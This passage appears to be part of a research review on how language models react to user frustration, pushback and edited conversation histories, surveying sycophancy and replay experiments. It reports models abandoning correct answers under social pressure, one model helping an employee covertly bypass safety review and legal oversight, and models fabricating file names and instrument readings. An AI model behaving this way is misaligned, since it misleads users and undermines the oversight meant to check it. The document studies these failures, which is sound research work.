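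Write p for the share of clips that a model labels frustrated. The first letter in brackets is the wording and the second is the voice, with N for neutral and F for frustrated. The model's sensitivity to wording is

S = ½ × {[p(F,N) − p(N,N)] + [p(F,F) − p(N,F)]}

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the four rates were 70.0%, 0.5%, 72.5% and 0.8%, in that order, so S was about 71 points. Its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points when the wording alone became frustrated. Luo and colleagues counted frustration as perceived if S was above 10 points. They counted behavior as changed if accuracy moved by more than 5 points and the 95% interval excluded zero. This gives four possible results, which they call regimes:

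| | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration perceived | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| Frustration not perceived | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

All eight models detected the frustrated wording, labeling 40–75% of these clips frustrated even when the voice was neutral, despite a prompt to ignore the words. Accuracy changed by at most 3.9 points, which Luo and colleagues classify as genuine robustness. This reading is reasonable for five of the models, but for the other three the 95% interval extends past 5 points, so a larger effect remains possible.

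The result for voice was very different. When the wording was neutral, the models labeled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. The frustration was mild, but the ten human listeners called 56% of the frustrated excerpts frustrated, compared with 25% of the neutral ones, and were right 65.3% of the time overall. On the same excerpts, the models were right 48–50% of the time, no better than guessing. Seven of the eight models did recognize strong acted anger in 73–100% of clips, so they could detect some emotion in speech.

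Seven models were about as accurate with the frustrated voice as with the neutral one, but this isn't evidence of robustness because they hadn't detected the frustration. The exception, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice, although it didn't report detecting frustration. That gain disappeared when the wording also expressed frustration.

"Not perceived" means that the model didn't report the frustration. In the two open models, a simple classifier could tell the two voices apart about two-thirds of the time, where chance is 50%, from activity in the part that processes audio. At the point where the model produces its answer, the classifier was right 61% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. A model that recognizes frustration when asked about it may still not register it while solving a math problem.

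The text studies didn't check whether the model perceived the user's tone. A model would easily notice "You poor creature", but it could miss quieter signs, such as a user who stops saying thanks. If replacing "ugh" with "ok" has no effect on the coding assistant, the experimenter should ask a separate copy of the model whether the user sounds annoyed. Without that check, the result can't show that the assistant is indifferent to annoyance, because it may not have detected any.

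### Separating pressure from information

Corrections are hard to vary because they often include an answer. "Are you sure?" expresses only doubt, while "No, it's B" also adds B to the context.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured how often six models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The rate was 10.3% when the experimenters simply asked again, 19.7% with a control for message length, and 66.5% after "The answer is X" with no source given. It fell to 15.2% when the answer named wasn't among the options. Attributing the wrong answer to experts had a larger effect than leaving it unattributed in all six models, but most of the switching didn't depend on attribution. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the claim that the model is wrong from the alternative answer, and finds that the alternative answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions.

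Comparing "Are you sure?" with "No, it's B" therefore mostly measures the effect of naming an answer. Other pairs of messages separate the parts of a correction better:

| First message | Second message | What the second adds |
|---|---|---|
| No comment on the answer | "Please double-check." | A request to reconsider |
| "Please double-check." | "The answer is B." | A suggested answer |
| "The answer is B." | "I'm certain the answer is B." | A person who holds that view |
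| "I don't think that's right." | "That's wrong, you useless machine." | Displeasure |
| "The answer is B." | "The answer is B", plus a reason the model can check | New information |

Comparing two messages that differ only in whether the person expresses conviction or displeasure isolates the effect of social pressure, because both messages suggest the same answer or neither suggests one. Adding a reason that can be checked provides information instead of social pressure.

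Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models on questions that each had answered consistently. When the user neutrally asked them to double-check, the models changed a right answer in 0–21% of conversations. When the user pushed for a specific wrong answer, the two GPT-6 models gave in at most 25% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B at least 96% of the time. These conditions differ in both pressure and whether the user suggested an answer, but the study also varied how forcefully the user pushed for the same answer. Stronger wording made only Ministral 14B more likely to concede, and it made both GPT-6 models less likely to. Extra pressure seems to have added little once the user had suggested an answer.

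When the user kept pushing, the models were most likely to concede at the first push. The conversations that continued past it were the ones in which the model was harder to move, so the lower concession rate at later pushes doesn't necessarily mean those pushes had less force.

In other conversations, the model started with a wrong answer and the user pushed for the right one. To combine the two cases, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

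d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of conversations in which the model accepts a right correction, F is the share in which it accepts a wrong one, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A model that accepts 80% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A model that yields equally often whether or not the user is right scores zero. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. One weakness of the measure is that H and F come from different questions, and a model may give up its wrong answers more easily because it was less confident in them.

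When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models conceded more readily and four became worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. The user named the book but didn't report its contents, so the models had nothing to check. *Who Flips?* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of evidence by removing overt social pressure and varying only the argument, its attribution and its source.

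Basta and colleagues also tested an explicit directive against social pressure. They added a system prompt that told the model to change an answer only if an argument or fact still held up when rechecked. When a user claimed authority for a wrong answer, the directive outweighed that claim, reducing Llama 3.3 70B's concessions from 97% to 11%. But it also made the model resist good corrections, reducing its acceptance of right answers from such users from 99% to 38%.

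### Challenges, insults and second thoughts

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide the most direct evidence about displeasure. They gave eleven models 240 moral questions, such as whether a narrator had acted wrongly. Each test showed the model the question, its own answer and one line from the user, then asked it to answer again. The control omitted the user's line. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, some disputed the answer without offering another, and two were insults. The table shows how many percentage points two of the lines added to the rate of changed answers in four of the models.

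| Model | User fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's tendency to yield to a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to its tendency to yield to a bare challenge. The models yielded less to the insults than to the civil challenges. The two kinds of message differ in more than hostility, so this doesn't prove that insults weaken a challenge, but there's no sign that they strengthen one.

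The effect of a contrary opinion depended heavily on the model's uncertainty. It was about 40 points larger when the model's own repeated answers to a question were close to evenly split than when they all agreed. Similarly, a complaint might easily get the coding assistant to drop a warning that it includes only half the time, but have much less effect on one that it always includes.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where one can check whether a changed answer is an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of control replies and in 70–91% of replies to four of the six civil lines. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work, and a contrary opinion made it give up right answers more often than wrong ones. The same message therefore led one model to recheck its answer and the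 other to give in, a difference that would be hidden by counting only changed answers.

### Repeated rejection and praise

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) compares seven rejections with seven neutral turns, which keeps the number of turns equal. The model's misbehavior rate was 65% after the rejections and 49% after the neutral turns, with a 95% interval of 11 to 20 points for the difference. The frustration in its replies built up turn by turn but nearly disappeared after one neutral message, while its self-reported negative feelings lasted longer. The rejections didn't make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, a separate task, so their influence may be fairly specific to the task the user rejected.

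In the Gemma experiment, Soligo and colleagues also put the whole conversation into a single user message, with Gemma's earlier replies quoted as ordinary text. By turn 8, 77% of replies still scored 5 or more for frustration. The content of the history evidently mattered more than whether it was split into chat turns.

Many studies of repeated pressure also change the message from turn to turn. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), users became more abusive over five turns. At each of the first three turns, none of the 384 replies showed what the paper calls hard disengagement, but 62 did at turn 5. The models may have reacted to the accumulated abuse or to the fifth message, which was the most abusive. Sending that message first would help separate these explanations.

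*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) keeps the repeated messages fixed. The user pushes for the same answer three times, either plainly or with an added sentence containing an emotional appeal or a fallacy. But the added sentences also restate the answer, so these versions add repetition as well as pressure.

In an experiment with no person involved, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) showed small models a failed tool call and varied how the transcript reported the failure. Neither rewording the error message nor adding an instruction not to repeat the call clearly changed the probability that the models would repeat it. Quoting the failed call a second time made them slightly more likely to repeat it. Similarly, a user who complains about an unwanted warning by pasting it back into the chat could make the model slightly more likely to give the warning again.

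Praise has received much less attention, and it is rare in the real conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated, whereas negative feedback is common in later turns. No published experiment seems to compare many turns of praise with many neutral turns. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and Zhang, who replaced the model's usual answer with one it gave only occasionally, then had the user agree with it. In eight of ten models, this agreement made the model more likely to keep the answer. However, the user's line also stated the verdict, so it wasn't pure approval.

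### What accuracy on single questions leaves out

Most of the tone studies measure accuracy on questions with one right answer, which doesn't depend on how the user feels. The user's feelings can more reasonably affect how long a reply is, how many warnings it contains and whether it encourages a plan. Distressed users in Shin and colleagues' experiment got more encouragement for risky plans, which is a good reason not to assume that emotion has little effect on behavior other than accuracy.

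Luo and colleagues examined style in the 89 tasks that tested instruction following. Frustrated wording from the user caused no detectable change in reply length or in the use of phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand". But the estimates are rough. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the 95% interval for the effect on length runs from 16 fewer words to 70 more. The tasks also specified much of each reply's form, which left little room for the user's mood to affect it.

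Pressure can also affect answers and actions differently. Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents and pressed them to change account details for unverified users. Five never did, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up right answers almost every time a user pushed.

Accuracy tests on single questions also miss any effect that operates through the model's later replies. For example, a model could answer exam questions equally well for rude and polite users but stop warning about deleted data after twenty irritable messages from a user.

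## Replaying a conversation with the model's own replies replaced

A model might stop warning about deleted data after twenty irritable messages from a user, partly because each reply without a warning made the next one more likely to omit it too. To measure this effect, researchers take a recorded conversation and change the model's earlier replies but keep the user's messages the same. Most of these studies score whether the model completes a task rather than whether it keeps its warnings, but the method works for either.

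### The same task, given at once or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits ordinary test questions into pieces called shards. In one question, the model must work out how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The sharded version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the building rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. Another model plays the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

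They tested 15 models on six kinds of task. When the user put all the shards into one message as a list, scores averaged 95% of those for the original question, so splitting the question had lost little information. When the user revealed at most one shard per turn, scores fell by 39% on average, and the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same question more than doubled.

Laban and Hayashi noticed that models guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on that answer. But a sharded conversation both splits the information into pieces and puts the model's own replies between them, so comparing its scores with those for a single question can't show which change causes the harm.

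In another condition, the user ended the sharded conversation by restating every shard in one message. GPT-4o then averaged 77% on four of the tasks, compared with 91% when it saw the same list with no conversation before it. Something in the earlier turns still lowered its score, but those turns contained the user's piecemeal messages as well as the model's replies, so the result only hints that the replies were responsible.

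### Replacing every earlier reply

Li and colleagues isolated the replies. They used the same six kinds of task and followed these steps:

1. Record a sharded conversation and score its final reply.
2. Keep the user's messages exactly as recorded.
3. Replace every reply except the last with "Acknowledged."
4. Have the same model write the last reply again.
5. Score the new reply and subtract the original score.

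Replacing the models' own replies raised the average score from .550 to .577 on a scale of 0 to 1, across five models and 2,973 conversations. The 95% interval for this .027 gain was .013 to .041. These models scored about .19 lower on average when the task was revealed gradually than when they received it all at once, with losses ranging from .137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to .224 (Qwen3-14B). Replacing the replies therefore recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The rest may come from receiving the task in pieces, or from the odd context that the replacement creates.

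The small average effect combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 50.9% of the failed conversations became successes, and 14.7% of the successful ones became failures. Because more than twice as many conversations had originally succeeded as failed, the net gain was 108 successes out of 1,924 conversations, or under 6 percentage points.

The effect also depended on the task and the model. Scores rose by .223 on tasks where the model turns a request into calls to other software and fell by .133 on programming tasks, so a model's own replies evidently hurt in some cases and help in others. An early tool call may contain guessed details that the model fails to correct later, whereas an early draft of a program is probably useful to build on, though Li and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Four models gained on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost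 .149.

### Why the length has to match

Replacing a page of text with one word also makes the context much shorter. If models do better with shorter contexts, scores would rise regardless of what the replies had contained.

To check whether the gain came from shortening the context, Li and colleagues also tried filler as long as the original replies. On 264 conversations, the short filler raised scores by .069 and the long filler by .068, so shortening the context doesn't seem to explain the gain. But the interval for the difference between these two increases is about −.04 to +.04, which doesn't exclude a length effect as large as the .027 gain in the full set. They also matched length by counting words separated by spaces, and the number of tokens still differed substantially.

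### Why an unedited rerun is needed

The comparisons so far have been between a new reply and the recorded one. But a model can do better on a second try even without an edit, which is a serious problem when researchers study conversations that went badly. Some of those went badly by chance and will tend to improve on any rerun, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a model solves a task on half of its tries, and a researcher edits and replays only the failed conversations. About half of those would succeed on a rerun even without the edit, so the researcher could wrongly credit the edit for the improvement. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation. When Laban and Hayashi did so for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points on the same question, revealed in pieces over several turns.

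Li and colleagues therefore took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and regenerated the last reply with and without the edit. Replacing all the earlier replies raised scores by .358 over the unedited rerun. This is good evidence that, for this model, the earlier replies caused much of the poor performance in conversations that had gone wrong. The study didn't run this control on the other four models, so chance probably accounts for some of the 50.9% of failures that the edit seemed to fix, and for some of the successes it seemed to harm.

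### Replacing one reply at a time

Replacing all of the model's replies can't show which one mattered. In Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues replace a single reply with "Acknowledged." and have the model rewrite every later reply, to capture the replaced reply's total effect.

They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full task, and made 1,440 single edits. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit raised the score. On average, editing raised the score at 31.5% of the positions tested in a conversation, lowered it at 10.8% and made no difference at 57.6%. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of editing it.

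It is easy to read too much into the 63.7%. Each conversation received about six edits, so it had six chances to improve. If an unedited rerun beat the recorded score 15% of the time (an invented figure), six independent reruns would include at least one improvement in

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

of conversations, with no edit having any effect.

The unedited rerun is the better baseline. On the same 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, single edits raised scores by an average of .0847 more than rerunning the later turns without an edit. Turn Surgery does find replies that affect scores, but of its 219 edits, 57 beat the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

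| What changed | Compared with | Conversations | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier replies, short filler | Recorded result | 2,973 | +.027 |
| All earlier replies, short filler | Recorded result | 264 | +.069 |
| All earlier replies, long filler | Recorded result | 264 | +.068 |
| All earlier replies, short filler | Unedited rerun | 40 (Qwen3-14B) | +.358 |
| One reply | Recorded result | 237 (degraded) | +.148 |
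| One reply | Unedited rerun | 40 (Qwen3-14B) | +.085 |

Only rows about the same group of conversations are directly comparable. For the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, replacing all of the model's replies helped about four times as much as replacing one. Replacing a single reply usually made no difference, which lowers the average, and the model may also have repeated the same mistake in the later replies it rewrote.

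A single replay also can't reliably identify the reply that spoiled a conversation, since only 71.7% of the large effects that Li and colleagues retested were consistent over three runs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which looks for the causes of failure in agents, avoids some of this noise by holding everything before one decision fixed, editing what the model can see, and sampling only that decision. This method takes less compute and its results are easier to interpret, but it misses any effect that builds up over later turns.

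*PivotOPD* (2026) adds two useful controls. Its agents work in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where a program can identify the turn at which an agent first went wrong. The experimenters corrected that turn, and as controls they either let the model retry it or corrected a different turn at random. These controls help separate the effect of fixing the mistake from the effect of a second chance or of any help at all. Agents succeeded 59.0% of the time after the correction, and 58.3% of the time when the mistake stayed in place and the experimenters forced the right action on the next two turns. Each figure has a margin of about 11 points, but agents can evidently recover with a bad turn still in the history.

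### Omitting and summarizing replies in real chats

Sharded test questions are artificial, so *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message given either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text or better. Replacing the replies with "[Response provided]" lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. The replies mattered so little partly because 36% of the later requests made sense on their own. On sharded math problems, omitting the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

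With the summaries, the models' new replies were also about 25% shorter at the median than with the full history, although nobody had asked for brevity. This is some of the best evidence that a model's earlier replies can influence the form of its later ones in ordinary chats. The summaries were both shorter and less detailed than the original replies, so it's unclear which difference made the new replies shorter.

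The placeholder condition is harder to interpret because it changed the instructions as well as the accumulated context. Huang and colleagues added a system prompt to explain the placeholders, and in it they also instructed the model to focus only on the user's latest message.

Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, where something from an earlier reply wrongly reappears in a later one. For example, a user asked for code with a different algorithm, and the model carried over a setting from the old code that introduced a bug. A model acting as judge found such errors in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. For 96 of these errors, they replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, and all 96 errors disappeared.

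They conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the errors, not the length of the context. That is probably right, but the test could hardly have given a different result, because a model can't carry over a setting from a reply that is no longer there. They also tested only replies that already contained an error, so some of the errors might have disappeared even if the conversation had been rerun unedited.

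Removing only part of each earlier reply may be a good compromise. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tests whether models can spot contradictions between a user's requirements. Keeping only the beginning and end of each earlier reply worked at least as well as keeping all of it. In *MAIGO* (2026), the model writes a reply during training with the full history in view, and a version of the context without its earlier replies serves as the reference for adjusting it.

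### Replacing replies with better or worse ones

An experimenter can also control how good the replies are instead of blanking them out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. The experimenters wrote the earlier replies and chose what share of the totals were wrong. They counted a new total as correct if the model had added properly to the previous one, even if that one was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the new total count as wrong.

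With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The design is strong because it varies the share of errors while keeping the number of turns fixed. Larger models were no less susceptible to the errors, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Reasoning didn't protect models in sharded conversations, perhaps because a sum is easier to recheck than a guess about what the user wants.

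In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a transcript of a real flight, with the pilot's messages fixed. In one version, each model's own replies stayed in the history. In the other, the real controller's words replaced them.

Under three light system prompts, it made little difference whether the history contained the models' own replies or the real controller's. Under a long, restrictive prompt, the models tended to answer just "Roger." when the pilot needed a real instruction, and each "Roger." in the history made another more likely. Replacing the models' replies in the history with the real controller's raised the similarity of their new replies to the controller's from .159 to .224, on a 0-to-1 scale of shared wording. The lightest prompt scored .244. These figures are for prompts that included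 a sample transcript from another flight.

The directive and the accumulated context interacted. The restrictive prompt started the pattern, and the models' own replies kept it going. Someone who tested only the light prompts would have concluded that the replies didn't matter.

Good replies in the history can also have bad effects. The real controller often gave wind and pressure readings. When the history included these, models began giving readings too, but with made-up numbers.

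### Filler that is not neutral

"Acknowledged." is very similar to "Roger.", so a history full of it could encourage short, empty replies. This might partly explain why programming scores fell when Li and colleagues used it, although the scores could also have fallen because the model could no longer see its earlier drafts.

A more basic problem for the coding assistant is that filler can preserve the pattern suspected of causing the change. Whether filler is neutral depends on the behavior being tested. If an experimenter replaces the dozen bare replies with "Acknowledged.", which contains no warning either, the conversation still has a dozen earlier assistant turns without one. So if the warnings stay away, the experimenter can't rule out the bare replies as the cause.

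The user's messages may not fit the filler either. In sharded conversations, models often ask questions, and the simulated user picks the next detail based on what was asked. After the edit, "20 an hour" may answer a question that is no longer in the conversation. A real user who received "Acknowledged." three times in a row would also complain or leave, but recorded messages can't change in response. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that a real pilot would challenge an unclear instruction, so their fixed transcript probably understates the harm from early errors.

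Tang and colleagues keep replayed conversations coherent by generating up to four versions of each text reply and using the one closest to the recording. In airline conversations, where the simulated user reacts to what the agent promises, they use the recorded reply if even the closest version is too different. This happened for less than 2% of replies. In 16–20% of the assistant's turns, they also had to add an instruction to get the right type of turn, such as a question instead of a tool call. This approach suits their purpose of tracing where information came from, but it would be a poor way to measure a behavior change because it suppresses the differences that an edit might cause.

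### When the replies describe real actions

An agent's replies also report what it has done to files, databases or accounts, and editing the report doesn't undo the action. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that stopped agents at 319 points after they had stored a wrong value in a planning task. Two other models then took over from copies of the same state, and the experimenters measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

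Rewriting the history to show, falsely, that the agent had stored the right value lowered that share from 50% to 44%, because the stored value was still wrong. Adding a user message that identified the error and gave the same correct value raised the share to 66%. A message of the same length with no useful content gave 51%, so adding a message made little difference by itself.

If the coding assistant runs its own commands, replacing "I've deleted the old table" with "Acknowledged." removes the mention of the deletion from the conversation, though the table is still gone. The next reply might then change because the model is missing that information rather than because it has no earlier reply to copy.

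### Whether models notice replies they did not write

A replay assumes that the model treats the inserted replies as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text in which the model chose the other option, either as a complete earlier reply or as the start of its current reasoning or answer.

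When asked whether someone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9–35% of the insertions that contradicted its preference, depending on the type of insertion, and never flagged an untouched conversation. But its behavior often changed even when it didn't recognize the insertion. When the insertion was a complete reply, the model went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still identifying the reply as its own. An insertion's writing style mainly affected whether models recognized it, and the preference it expressed mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

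A replay can therefore understate how much the conversation history influences a model. If an experimenter writes a dozen replies without warnings for an assistant that nearly always adds them, the assistant may start adding warnings again more readily than it would after writing a dozen such replies itself.

Models rarely mention that their replies have been replaced. When Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Formatting can also reveal an edit. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue. Removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages, so experimenters should check the raw text the model receives.

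An edit can affect a model's replies even when the model doesn't mention it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", while 19 open models were writing. The models stated that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of replies, but between 62% and 97% of each model's replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Some models called the word a typo or a joke of their own. GPT-5.2 also blamed itself in one of the tests with Wikipedia filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". Huang and colleagues suggest that models may give special weight to text that appears to be their own earlier writing.

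Even well-written replacements can change behavior if a different model wrote them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model strongly favors one next word and high when it spreads probability across many. Across several families of chat models, entropy was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text than when it read text from elsewhere. The difference between a model's own replies and another model's was nearly absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Swapping in another model's replies could therefore make a large model's behavior more variable, even if the replies contain the same advice.

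For the coding assistant, the best replacements are probably replies the same model wrote to the same requests without the directive or the complaint, since those replies contain warnings naturally. As a control, the experimenter could also paste in warning-free replies from a second run of the original conversation. If that swap changes the behavior rate, something about the pasted text other than its lack of warnings caused the change.

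## Replaying a conversation with the user's or operator's words edited

Replacing the assistant's earlier replies shows what those replies contributed to a change in behavior. To test whether an instruction or complaint caused the change, an experimenter keeps those replies fixed and edits the words of the user, or of the operator who wrote the system prompt. The same few words often convey both an instruction and a tone, so an edit to one can easily change the other.

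### Four edits to a suspected message

An experimenter can delete the message, paraphrase it, keep the directive but neutralize the tone, or keep the tone but remove the directive. For the coding assistant, the edits might look like this, with the user's request for the next script always left in place:

| Edit | Turn 3 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | "just give me the code" | "ugh, another lecture" |
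| Delete | Only the request for the script | Only the request for the script |
| Paraphrase | "just send me the code" | "ugh, another sermon" |
| Keep the directive, neutralize the tone | "Please reply with only the code." | "Please leave out the warnings." |
| Keep the tone, remove the directive | "ugh, this database" | "ugh" |

The original contains both a directive and a tone. One edit keeps only the directive, another keeps only the tone, and the deletion removes both. The paraphrase is a control that measures how much the behavior rate changes when only the wording does.

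Suppose an unedited rerun omits the warning at turn 20 in 90% of samples, and deleting the instruction at turn 3 lowers this to 50%. If the polite instruction keeps the rate near 90% and "ugh, this database" lowers it to about 50%, the directive caused the difference. The opposite result would mean the assistant was responding to impatience. If both edits keep the rate near 90%, either the directive or the impatience is enough on its own. If both lower it to 50%, the assistant may need the two together, or the edits may have removed something else that mattered. If the paraphrase alone lowers the rate to 50%, the exact wording matters, and the experimenter should try several versions of every edit before drawing any conclusion.

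Even if deleting the instruction has no effect, the instruction may have started the change, because its influence may remain in the recorded replies. The experimenter can check this by regenerating the replies from turn 3 onward.

Suppose that, at turn 7, deleting the complaint lowers the rate from 90% to 80%. The most informative edit is then to replace the complaint with just "ugh". If the rate stays at 90%, displeasure was enough to produce the complaint's effect. If it falls to 80%, the word "lecture" mattered, probably because it told the assistant what to stop doing.

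Replacing the complaint with "Please leave out the warnings" gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the edit states outright what the complaint only hinted at. If the rate stays high, an explicit instruction at turn 7 would have changed the behavior, but the complaint may have changed it in some other way.

Even "just give me the code" is awkward to edit because "just" both conveys impatience and limits the reply to code. "Please give me the code" sounds calmer but also drops the limit, so an assistant that added a warning would no longer be disobeying.

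### An automated search for causes

The four edits require a suspect, and the words that caused a behavior may look harmless. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They built it to test interpretability tools and models' predictions about themselves, but it also works as a general method for finding causes. It has four steps:

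1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a separate classifier applies the question to every answer.
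4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The pipeline then turns individual edits into claims that the edit changes the behavior. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the behavior rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out edits with effects in between.

With 30 answers per version, the 95% interval around a difference can extend about 25 points either way, so chance will almost never produce a 50-point effect, even over 15 edits. The judgments that a claim is false are less certain, because an edit with a measured effect of 15 points could have a true effect of 40. The complaint at turn 7, with its 10-point effect, would usually count as making no difference. CHIVE is good at finding causes with large effects but would need many more samples to rule out those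 with small effects.

Some edits change more than the investigator intended, especially in long transcripts. A judge model compares the original and edited prompts without seeing the results and flags any edit that changed several things. In another check, an agent makes the edit again from a general description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", to see whether the effect returns. Each of these filters kept about 90% of the claims. A third filter removes vague explanations, such as the claim that a story's combination of elements made the model choose a particular name for a character.

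A complete investigation costs about $1–2 in fees for the investigator and judge models, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also misled the model, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't.

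Two other cases involved operators' instructions. One model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the pipeline traced this to a system-prompt line about being "direct, honest, and bold". That line is about the model's manner and doesn't mention oversight. Another model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Much as in the coding example, an instruction about format kept the model from telling the user something they needed to know.

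A word's connotation can also change a model's behavior, even when the word is not part of a directive or feedback. A model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but "hooked" suggests addiction, so a researcher would have been wrong to treat the second phrase as a harmless paraphrase of the first.

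Karvonen and colleagues selected these cases by hand, apparently to show a range of causes, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs. They also treat only the measured effects of the edits as established, since the investigator's explanation of those effects may be incomplete.

CHIVE scores only the next answer after an edit, so it misses effects that build up through later replies. Its WildChat prompts are also limited to 8,000 characters, and 20 turns of code would probably exceed that.

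### Editing the message before a conversation goes wrong

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) edited conversations at the point where the chatbot first behaved badly. A language model played users with 30 psychological profiles, such as a person with mania who wants permission for a risky plan. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a judge model rated how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10. The researchers then selected 518 conversations and branched each one at the first reply that scored at least 7.

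In one experiment, a model rewrote the user message just before the concerning reply. The rewrite was meant to keep the user, context and tone but put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot then answered both the original message and the rewrite. Answering the original again guards against regression to the mean.

The calmer message made the reply much less concerning (t = −38.29). The t statistic depends on sample size as well as effect size. With 518 conversations, it corresponds to an average drop of about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences, which is very large for a change to one message. The result is similar for the 482 conversations in the plotted results.

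It is unknown whether this effect lasted, because the researchers measured only the immediate reply. They tested a different edit over five turns, rewriting the chatbot's concerning reply and letting the simulated user and the chatbot continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning (t = −9.33). Over the five turns, the estimated difference between the branches was 0.41 points on the 10-point scale. It did not fade significantly, which is encouraging, but the difference is small and five turns is a short test.

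The user-message experiment shows that the last message strongly affected the reply, but it doesn't show which part of the message was responsible. A message that puts less pressure on the chatbot may demand less, express less emotion, or describe a less dangerous plan. The instruction to preserve the tone suggests that the edit mainly changed the user's request, but nobody tested these possibilities separately.

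The judge could also have contributed to the effect. It rated only the chatbot's final reply, but it read the whole conversation, including the edited message. "That sounds exciting" is more concerning after a user announces a reckless plan than after a calm message, so the score could fall even if the chatbot wrote the same words. Whether a reply contains a warning is easier to judge without reference to the user's message.

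### Small changes to a real person's request

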